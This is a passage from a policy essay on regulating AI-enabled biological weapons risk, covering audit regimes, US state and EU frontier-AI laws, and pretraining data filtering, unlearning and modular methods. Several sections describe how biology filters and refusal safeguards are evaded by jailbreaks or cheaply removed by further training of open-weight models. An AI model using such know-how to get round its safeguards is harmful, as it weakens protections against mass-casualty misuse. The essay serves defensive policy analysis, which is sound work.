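A government that regulates in advance still has to decide what to require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or methods a company must use. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the company to analyse its own hazards and plan how to deal with them, often with records or audits to show whether it followed the plan.

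For a biology classifier, a technology-based rule might require a particular filtering method, and a performance-based rule might set the share of test attacks the filter must stop. Both would be direct controls, whereas a legal duty to have a safety framework is a management-based rule.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance-based rules suit risks whose results the government can measure cheaply, and that technology-based rules suit industries where companies work in similar ways and methods change slowly. If neither condition holds, the case for management-based rules is strongest, because they use the companies' own knowledge.

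AI-assisted biological weapons do not fit either condition well. Attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that a safeguard works. Developers range from companies that host general-purpose language models to academics who post biological models online, and their methods can change within months.

Other industries have tried management-based rules. American meat inspectors once checked carcasses by sight and smell, which do not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the points where they could control contamination, set a limit at each one, monitor it and correct any breach. After the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators introduced similar duties for companies handling hazardous chemicals, with audits every three years. A Massachusetts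 law on toxic chemicals only required companies to write a plan for using less of them, not to carry it out.

The comparison with food safety makes AI safeguards look easier to check than they are. An inspector can test meat for bacteria to get some idea of whether a company's plan is working. An auditor at an AI company can count blocked requests and run test attacks, but cannot sample the real attackers whom the safeguards missed. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that companies will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can make them take public goals seriously. Management-based regulation therefore also needs a regulator that can tell a serious plan from a superficial one.

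Performance-based rules may still be possible if regulators can find a good substitute for the result they care about, one that auditors can measure and that tracks the real danger. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends that government define the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. This approach depends on finding such a substitute. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives a broader example, the principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and explains that developers have to work out for themselves how to comply with it. Such a principle will not go out of date, but an auditor would have trouble deciding whether a developer had met it.

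### A worked comparison

The choice between auditing a developer's safeguard and mandating a different one depends on how many developers comply and how well the safeguard works. A simple model combines them:

harm avoided = expected harm × share of developers complying × effectiveness of the safeguard

Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, counting only the harm that AI adds. The figures below are invented. Suppose the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the safeguard developers have chosen prevents 60% of that harm wherever they apply it properly.

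| | Developers complying | Effectiveness | Harm avoided per year | Gain over no audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguard, no audit | 70% | 60% | $420 million | none |
| Developer's safeguard, with audit | 95% | 60% | $570 million | $150 million |
| Mandated safeguard, when new | 95% | 80% | $760 million | $340 million |
| Mandated safeguard, once outdated | 95% | 50% | $475 million | $55 million |

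The mandate is worth more than twice as much as the audit when it is new, but little more than a third as much once it is outdated. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that mandated technology tends to become outdated because a company that must use one method has less reason to look for a better one.

How quickly the government revises its rule can matter as much as how good the rule was at the start. Suppose the mandated safeguard's effectiveness falls steadily from 80% to 50% over three years, while developers choosing their own safeguards under an audit would have kept theirs at 60% by updating them. The mandate averages 65%, which is better than the audit. If the government leaves the rule unrevised for another three years and effectiveness stays at 50%, the six-year average falls to 57.5%, which is worse than the audit.

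Both options also block some legitimate research. Suppose the audit leads more developers to apply their filters properly, which costs $30 million a year in lost research, while the stricter mandate costs $130 million. The audit's net gain is then $120 million a year and the stricter mandate's is $210 million. The outdated mandate loses $75 million a year, so the government would do better to repeal it even without a replacement.

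The model does not account for attackers switching developers. Even at a 95% compliance rate, an attacker refused by one developer can try another. If half of those stopped then succeeded with a model from a developer that did not comply, every figure for harm avoided would halve. The reduction would be larger if the remaining 5% included a capable open-weight model.

### From severity to direct control

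If the expected harm is ten times greater and the research costs stay the same, the outdated mandate, which previously did more harm than good, is worth $420 million a year after costs. Greater severity can therefore justify a safeguard that would otherwise be too expensive. But the audit is now worth $1.47 billion, so it is still the better choice, and choosing the mandate instead is a much more costly mistake than before.

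Severe harm is therefore not enough to justify direct control. The government also needs a safeguard that works and a regulator able to choose it and keep it up to date, and society must be able to tolerate the burden. However terrible an outbreak might be, a filter would be just as easy to evade, and officials still could not control a model that people had already downloaded.

Greater severity may make the regulator's job harder. Road safety officials can learn from thousands of crashes a year, but officials trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened get almost no feedback on their rules. Blocking research may also do more harm if it would have produced vaccines or treatments, because their absence would matter more in a worse outbreak.

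Expected harm also depends on the probability of the disaster, which cannot be inferred from its size. An outbreak costing $1 trillion adds $1 billion a year to expected harm if AI raises its annual probability by one in a thousand, but only $100 million if AI raises it by one in ten thousand. The trials of novices do not come close to distinguishing between these two increases in probability.

Defenders of direct control can reply that waiting for better evidence is also risky, and that excessive caution is easier to correct than a pandemic. This is a good argument for temporarily restricting a hosted model, since the developer can lift the restriction as soon as the evidence improves. It is an even stronger argument for checks before an open-weight release, which nobody can undo, but a much weaker one for a permanent rule. It also applies to other precautions, such as screening DNA orders,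 so a government convinced of the harm's severity would still have to compare what each measure could achieve.

### Concentrated power and lost resilience

Direct control gives power to whoever operates it. Officials who decide who may use the most capable models could favour allies or punish critics, and a large developer could welcome strict rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. If developers keep using a restricted model themselves, they gain an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders have less chance to discover what the model can do and prepare for it.

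One reply to this objection is that power is already concentrated. Without regulation, a few companies decide who may use their models and for what, and outsiders cannot appeal. Unrestricted access would not necessarily spread power widely either, because few people can afford the computing power to run the most capable models at scale. The objection still affects how a government should design its controls. Blocking a narrow set of biological tasks gives officials less power than deciding who may use a model at all, and published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would limit that power further. Audits concentrate less power because the developer keeps the decision about safeguards, although a government can still influence auditors if it licenses them.

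Another objection is that restrictions could leave society less able to cope with an outbreak, because widespread access to capable models might help researchers detect and understand a new disease and develop treatments. Sherwood Randall proposes to deter attackers partly by making biological attacks less likely to succeed or spread, for example by monitoring wastewater, sequencing pathogens and keeping spare capacity to make medicines. On this view, the industries and laboratories that support innovation also support defence. The Belfer Center paper on dual-use biotechnology warns that overreaching regulation could slow American biomedical research, while weak regulation could permit a catastrophe.

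Resilience cannot fully replace prevention, because even a fast vaccine comes too late for the first victims. Giving vetted defenders access before the general public would preserve some of the benefit, but only if the vetting did not exclude too many of the people who could help.

Governments can rely more on measures outside the models while an attack takes weeks and requires DNA orders, specialised equipment or controlled materials, because authorities then have something to monitor and time to intervene. If attacks became quick, cheap and easy to hide, authorities would have fewer chances to detect and stop them. That would strengthen the case for controlling models and increase the pressure for much more intrusive surveillance.

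## Rules for developers and audits of whether they keep to them

California, New York and Illinois have so far regulated the most capable AI models indirectly. Their laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but do not specify which biological questions to block or whose identity to check. From 2028, Illinois will also require these developers to pay an independent auditor to check that they follow their framework. European Union law formally goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks of their most capable models, but it leaves them considerable freedom over how they do so.

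### From trigger to penalty

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the fullest version of the process. Its main duties apply to a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The company must then publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards they trigger, how it protects the model from theft and how it makes sure staff follow the framework.

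The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a release by arguing that an earlier model already gave out similar information.

The company hires an auditor once a year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviation, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

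The auditor can recommend corrections but not order them, so pressure to act has to come from publicity, customers or the state. The law includes civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but most of the incidents the definition lists involve actual harm. A developer would not normally have to report that a user got past a biology filter if nobody was hurt, so officials might learn of such a near miss only from the annual audit, if at all.

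### Why regulate the company

The Illinois trigger combines features of the model with features of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger mainly on features of the company. They object to triggers based on the model partly because a threshold for training compute can miss small but capable models. They also object to rules on particular uses because these can apply very broadly. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Rules on use have a further weakness against biological weapons, because that use is already a crime.

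They argue that some dangers arise from the company as a whole. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent both. Testing a model would reveal none of these failures. In one of their examples, a developer's most capable model lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but a weaker model in the same company has it. Each could look acceptable on its own, but together they could create a serious risk. The size of that risk would depend on the company's security and on who inside it can use both models.

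Some writers compare AI developers with banks. A bank's product can suddenly become risky if one of the bank's own processes fails, so financial regulation often applies to the institution. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which works because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

The comparison with banks suits a hosted model well, because a biology classifier protects people only while the developer keeps it running, and an engineer can change it at any time. An open-weight model is more like the pill. The developer's processes no longer affect it after release, so checking the model before release would be more useful than supervising the company every year.

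Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is spending of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect some companies to try splitting this spending between subsidiaries, but courts already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and few firms could plausibly be at the frontier. The American states use revenue instead. A well-funded laboratory could spend billions on training while selling almost nothing, and escape the heavier duties in Illinois until the year after its sales rose sharply.

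What a covered company should have to do is a separate matter, and here they describe a range without endorsing any point on it:

- At the light end, developers disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities they discover.
- A stronger version requires them to adopt procedures for identifying and managing particular risks.
- Beyond that, they might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent safety auditors before high-stakes decisions.
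- At the heavy end are rules like those for nuclear power stations, with operating licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

They do say that some kind of meaningful transparency seems warranted. They would have developers disclose at regular intervals and before major decisions, because tying disclosure to new models would require the law to define what counts as one. Illinois kept the older approach and asks for a report with each new or "substantially modified" model. They also concede that rules for large companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers, and they have no very good answer to this large gap, which matters more for biology than for most subjects.

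### Disclosure, conformance and a duty to be safe

Laws on safety frameworks can impose duties of different strength. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish what it does, so a developer with a weak biology classifier complies by describing the classifier accurately. A conformance duty requires the developer to do what it published, so a developer that promised to run the classifier on all traffic would breach the duty by exempting a large client. A substantive safety duty requires the developer to keep the risk acceptably low whatever it published, so a weak classifier could be a breach even if it ran as described.

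California nearly adopted a substantive rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and other critical harms, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, the 2025 law that followed, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own framework, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It does not require an audit.

New York's RAISE Act now follows much the same pattern. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework from January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. New York could therefore make its requirements more specific without passing another law.

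| Law | Timing | What developers must do | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework and adhere to it | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statements from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Required every year |
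| California SB 813 | State sets criteria for verifiers by January 2028 | Nothing new | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors by January 2029 | Nothing new | Only registered auditors may offer audits of compliance with state law |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties in force since August 2025 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Supervision by the EU AI Office |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Fines are small in all three. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that California caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a company large enough to fall under these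 laws, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations would cost more, but a developer would probably worry more about a published finding that it had broken its own safety promises than about the fine.

The two California laws of September 2026 regulate auditors, not developers. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and bars them from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts barred them from such jobs for a year after the audit, which would have done more to prevent auditors from writing lenient reports in the hope of being hired. SB 813 creates an official designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one.

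European law comes closer to imposing a substantive duty. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to assess and mitigate that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways to do so, and the European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to comply with the Act. Providers that do not sign the Code must show that their own approach is good enough. The Code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

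ARI's claim that no existing law requires adequate safety practices is therefore too broad. It is true of the American states, but European law does require mitigation, although nobody has settled how much is enough.

Specialised biological models may fall outside all of these laws. The Illinois law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, which probably excludes a model trained on DNA alone. The EU AI Act's wording is ambiguous, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it would be desirable for the Act to cover ESM3, a protein model, and similar models.

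### An audit of one safeguard

An imaginary developer makes three promises in its framework. It will run a biology classifier on every request to its most capable model, ensure the classifier blocks at least 95% of dangerous test requests, and have a person review each flagged account within 24 hours. The figures are invented.

The auditor starts with documents, such as the company's own test results, the list of approved exceptions and the record of changes to the classifier's cut-off, to establish what the company promised, who signed it off and whether the company tested the classifier before release. A missing test report is good evidence of a breach, but a complete file is weaker evidence of compliance because engineers may have changed the system since the documents were written.

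Logs record what the system did, so an auditor can use them to check whether the classifier scored every request. If the model answered 400 million requests in a month and the classifier scored only 392 million, the auditor can ask about the other eight million, and might trace them to one big customer whose traffic never reaches the filter. Comparing totals is a much better way to find unscored requests than sampling. If an auditor picked 3,000 requests at random and found that the classifier had scored them all, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the unscored share was below about 0.1%, which could still be about 400,000 requests a month. Logs also show whether reviewers looked at flagged accounts within the promised 24 hours, but not how carefully.

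The company keeps the logs, so the auditor needs some way to check them. The auditor could send harmless, marked requests and look for them in the records. This would show whether the logging works, but it could not rule out that someone had deleted earlier records.

Independent tests measure how well a classifier blocks dangerous requests. Suppose the auditor sends 500 test requests that the developer has never seen and the classifier blocks 470, or 94%. The margin of error puts the true rate between about 92% and 96%, so the auditor cannot tell whether the developer has missed its 95% target. A bigger test would narrow the range, but no test of this kind can establish how the classifier performs against real attackers, who choose their own wording and can try again after a refusal. The tests also need biologists to write realistic requests and to judge whether an answer that got through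 was dangerous. Illinois asks that auditors have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, but does not mention biology.

Interviews reveal practices that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the team relaxes the filter when the service slows, or that a sales manager can get an exception approved over the phone. The Illinois auditor also has to assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority, which seems to require talking to them and to the people below them. Staff may be mistaken, or guarded if they think a manager will hear what they said, so the auditor should check their statements against the logs. The Illinois rules help a little here. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

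The law guarantees only part of this access. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The Act does not expressly mention testing the model or interviewing staff, so auditors would have to argue that proper auditing standards require both. The developer may also require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking for security reasons. Some restriction is sensible when the material includes dangerous biological information, but an auditor who cannot take notes will have trouble defending a critical finding later.

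In this example, the auditor would find that the developer had broken its promise to screen every request. The developer could fix this quickly by sending the big customer's traffic through the classifier. The auditor would not assess whether the 95% target was high enough, because the developer chose that target and the audit took it as given.

### What European regulators cannot yet compare

A regulator would need to compare developers to judge such targets, and in Europe it often cannot. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they assess biological risk. The choice of test matters a great deal, as the gap between the computer-based and laboratory trials of novices showed. A developer free to choose its test could report whichever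 kind of result it preferred, even if the test itself was honest.

GovAI also finds that assessments concentrate on a model's ordinary public release and cover trusted access programmes less consistently. These programmes may change the risk considerably, in ways that an assessment of the public release doesn't cover. Vetting users lowers the risk, but vetted users often receive a version with fewer safeguards, which raises it.

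The last gap is that the EU AI Office, which supervises these duties, has limited information about how developers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying biological findings before and after release. A developer could detect a suspicious pattern of requests and do nothing, and the Office might never find out.

Five of GovAI's nine recommendations have priority. Developers should evaluate their trusted access programmes, set up processes for monitoring and reporting biological incidents, report how well their safeguards stand up to misuse, name the response they will make at each capability threshold, and report uplift in a standard format. Naming the responses would help an auditor most, because an auditor can check a commitment like "We will run a classifier on all traffic and restrict access to vetted users", while "We will apply appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to breach.

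These are experts' proposals, and nobody has tested whether they would reduce the risk. Some also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. GovAI has inside knowledge of the field, partly because it belongs to a group that the Office has hired for related work. SecureBio, which will develop the biological threat evaluations, lists GovAI as a fellow member (SecureBio, 2026). The Office will therefore have some tests that developers did not design, though these will come from a rather small circle of specialists.

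### When the developer rewrites the framework

Better reporting does not prevent a developer from lowering its own standard. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. An auditor checking conformance after the change could therefore have passed Anthropic even if it continued development without adequate safeguards, provided it had no such lead.

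California's SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. The Illinois law would not have prevented it either, because it lets a developer materially change its framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic's decision has some merit. If one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, anyone seeking dangerous help can go to the competitors, and the careful developer loses influence over the industry. A framework that nobody could revise would also lock in early mistakes, and the new policy did add regular risk reports. But the argument about competitors supports a common legal standard at least as well as a weaker private one, because a developer that fears losing ground to less careful rivals should want a rule that binds them all.

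ARI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework and that OpenAI released it without certain safeguards that critics believed the framework required. The framework's wording was arguably loose enough to allow this. An audit could have helped, because an independent reader would have had to say what the framework meant and whether OpenAI had followed it. An audit would help much less in a case like Anthropic's, where the company changed the text openly and then followed it.

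ARI says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. These cases were not specifically about biology, but the same documents contain the biological safeguards.

Making frameworks legally binding may even encourage developers to promise less. When frameworks were voluntary, an ambitious commitment was good publicity, and breaking it had few consequences. Once a state can fine a developer for breaking a commitment, a cautious lawyer will want to replace "block at least 95%" with "apply suitable measures". The Illinois law limits this by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover, but it sets no standard for how precise the commitments must be.

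### Auditing whether the safeguard is good enough

Auditors can check whether developers follow the rules and also judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the danger. ARI wants independent assurance to confirm both that standards are effective and that developers follow them. It wants the government to do this work at first because a private market for such checks does not yet exist.

ARI recommends building these checks around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The aviation and energy industries have long used safety cases. The imaginary developer would have to explain why blocking 95% of dangerous requests was enough, what might happen with the other 5%, and which assumptions its argument depended on. If it assumed, for example, that account reviewers catch most people who keep trying, the auditor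 could test that. A developer that had quietly lowered its target would have to justify the new figure, whereas a conformance audit only requires the developer to meet it.

The obstacle is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Financial auditors work from accounting rules that someone else wrote, and AI auditors have nothing comparable for biology. One substitute would be to compare a developer's framework with those of its industry peers. This would expose a company that had fallen behind the others, but it would miss the problem if every leading developer weakened its framework in the same year. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using peers' risk procedures for a narrower purpose, to identify which decisions are risky enough to require an independent auditor.

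A government could write the standard itself. A 2026 draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission write two levels of standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and advanced ones would have reflected emerging best practice. The enacted law includes neither level and focuses on who qualifies as a verifier.

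An auditor can fail a classifier for blocking too little only if somebody has set a minimum level of performance. Auditing developers against that minimum is very close to direct control, though they can still choose how to reach the minimum, as under any performance-based rule.

### Private bodies that would set the standard

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes that competing private bodies set standards, with the government authorising and overseeing them. A developer could opt in to supervision by one of these bodies, and would be protected from lawsuits over misuse if it met that body's heightened standard of care.

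Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety works best, so Ball proposes trying different standards, costs and methods of checking at the same time. A private body could also pass safety information between developers who might breach antitrust law by sharing it directly. Speed is attractive for a biology classifier because a certifier could raise the required block rate within weeks of learning about a new jailbreak, while a legislature might take years.

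Competition could also lower standards, because developers would choose their certifier and a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a certifier's authority. But officials would first have to notice the leniency, which takes much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to let them do without. The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer unconcerned about biological misuse could stay out.

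ARI rejects the scheme's central bargain and says compliance should never create immunity or a presumption against liability. It wants mandatory standards with the government as the final authority. Under its proposal, private assurers could take over some of the checking later, with government approval.

California's legislature has already debated a version of this argument. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the source of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which would have given civil immunity to developers whose models had a certificate from a private body designated by the attorney general. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another draft, under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had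 taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The law that passed has neither provision, but it makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit.

Business groups objected even to registering auditors. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to an unofficial summary by Citizen Portal. The complaint is fair, and it is an even stronger argument against granting immunity on an auditor's word. It is a weaker reason to wait, because auditors are unlikely to develop standards for work that nobody commissions. Illinois will be the first to require audits, in 2028, a year before California has to open its register. In both states, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. A state agency could instead assign auditors and charge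 developers for them, which would remove the temptation to shop for a lenient one. But developers would probably object to opening their most sensitive biological tests to someone they had not picked.

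## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models

Most safeguards in developers' frameworks, such as refusal training and classifiers, act on a finished model. With data filtering, the developer leaves selected hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it and a jailbreak can extract less. Filtering also limits what the model can do for every user, including those with good reasons for asking.

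### From definition to test

Developers must define what is hazardous before they can filter it out, which is difficult in biology. A paper on how a virus enters human cells is useful to a vaccine designer and possibly to an attacker. Removing only documents about weapons leaves most of the relevant science in place, but removing all of virology makes the model of little use to people who study disease.

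The developer then has to use software to find the hazardous documents among hundreds of millions of others. Hazardous documents are so rare that most of the documents removed by even an accurate filter are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 documents in 100 million are hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would remove 9,500 hazardous documents and about a million harmless ones, and miss 500 hazardous ones. A stricter setting would catch some of those 500 but also remove more harmless scientific documents.

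After removing the flagged documents, the developer trains the model and tests it on both hazardous topics and ordinary biology. The best comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data, since a low score on hazardous topics might only show that the model is weak at everything.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such twins. The team, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, built language models with 6.9 billion parameters and trained each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Their software first searched every document for terms typical of research on biological threats and flagged more than 8% of documents for a closer look. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then separate the hazardous documents from ordinary biology. The filtering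 took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second step and removed every flagged document.

The researchers tested the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while blind guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their scores on general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, and school and college biology did not noticeably fall.

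Anthropic reported a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful abilities. The two teams used different models and tests, so the figures do not show whose filter was better.

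### Refusal, unlearning and tampering

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, where a user may still reach it with a jailbreak. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after training, for example by scrambling the model's internal processing whenever a hazardous topic comes up. For a developer that already has a model, unlearning is much cheaper than filtering the training data, which requires training a new model.

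Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than erase it. It has generally had little tamper resistance, which is the amount of work needed to undo a safeguard by altering the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have consistently been enough to reverse existing unlearning methods.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had undergone circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods of this kind. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. The team then trained both on biology text related to threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the circuit-broken ones. When the team instead trained the models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the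 filtered models gained no knowledge of threats. Companies routinely train models further on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a fragile safeguard.

Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix a failed safeguard or recall the model once people have downloaded it. These models also trail the best hosted ones by only months. In 2026 a RAND team led by Steph Guerra tested several open-weight models and found their abilities comparable to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards that make the models refuse questions was easy and cheap, and within reach of many capable actors. This finding shows that the safeguards are weak, but it does not measure the chance of an outbreak.

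Filtering is harder to undo, but not by much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model for a hundred steps could probably continue for thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it. Getting the text may be the harder part. Making the WMDP test questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000, even though that material is fairly harmless. A filter's protection therefore depends more on how hard it is to collect the removed text than on the price of computing.

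### Larger models and newer methods

The leading companies' models are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters. The main follow-ups of 2026 used models smaller than that, but trained them at several sizes, which gives some idea of how the results change with size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They filtered individual words and phrases as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent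 was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. Filtered models could still be trained to refuse medical questions, despite a concern that they might not recognise the subject they were meant to refuse.

This trend shows that the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin widens as models grow, which doesn't mean that larger filtered models are safer. A filtered model can still improve on the hazardous subject as it grows, only more slowly than its twin, and its usefulness to an attacker depends on its own ability rather than on the size of the gap.

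In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. This larger amount was still only about two million tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the model's training data.

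In the same experiment, filtering alone resisted retraining on only about 100,000 tokens, compared with hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested it with factual questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. A rule requiring resistance to a given amount of retraining would therefore be of little use unless it also specified how to measure that resistance.

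Another method would let a developer keep hazardous knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a language model and trained it so that what it learned from virology papers was stored largely in one of them. Other modules covered cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. Deleting the virology module had roughly the same effect as filtering the virology papers out of the training data. Because a single training run produced versions with and without virology, a trusted access programme could give the first to vetted users and the second to everyone else. The method also worked much better than filtering when only some of the hazardous data was labelled.

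In models of up to five billion parameters, the modules produced results close to those of filtering. Their resistance to retraining is less certain, because the team's attack used only about half a million tokens. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, says it has not tested the method at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model.

### Viral data and biological models

Leaving data out matters even more for biological AI models, which have few other safeguards and are often open. Developers of the DNA model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans and other animals, plants and fungi. They kept the viruses that infect bacteria, so the exclusion did not prevent the bacteriophage designs.

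At first, the exclusion left Evo 2 performing poorly on tasks about the genomes of viruses that infect people, according to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. But some of the same researchers then trained the published model further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen, as well as some changes that matter for immunity. Further training can therefore narrow the gap left by the exclusion, but how much of it closed is unknown because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such exclusions slow or deter adversaries but do not block them, and warns that language models could help people with less skill remove these safeguards.

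Maiwald and colleagues supplied the missing comparison for another type of biological model, training protein models of up to three billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations in them, but almost unchanged on other proteins. Most of the loss on mutations came from a single family, the retroviruses, and predictions for some other families barely changed. Further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost ability for under $80 of computing, even with the largest model. The difficulty of finding the excluded text might protect a filtered language model, but it gives little protection here because most of the necessary data is public.

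If data is what an attacker lacks, a government could control data as well as models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank data by how much it might contribute to an AI model's dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data covered, in outline | Access |
|---|---|---|
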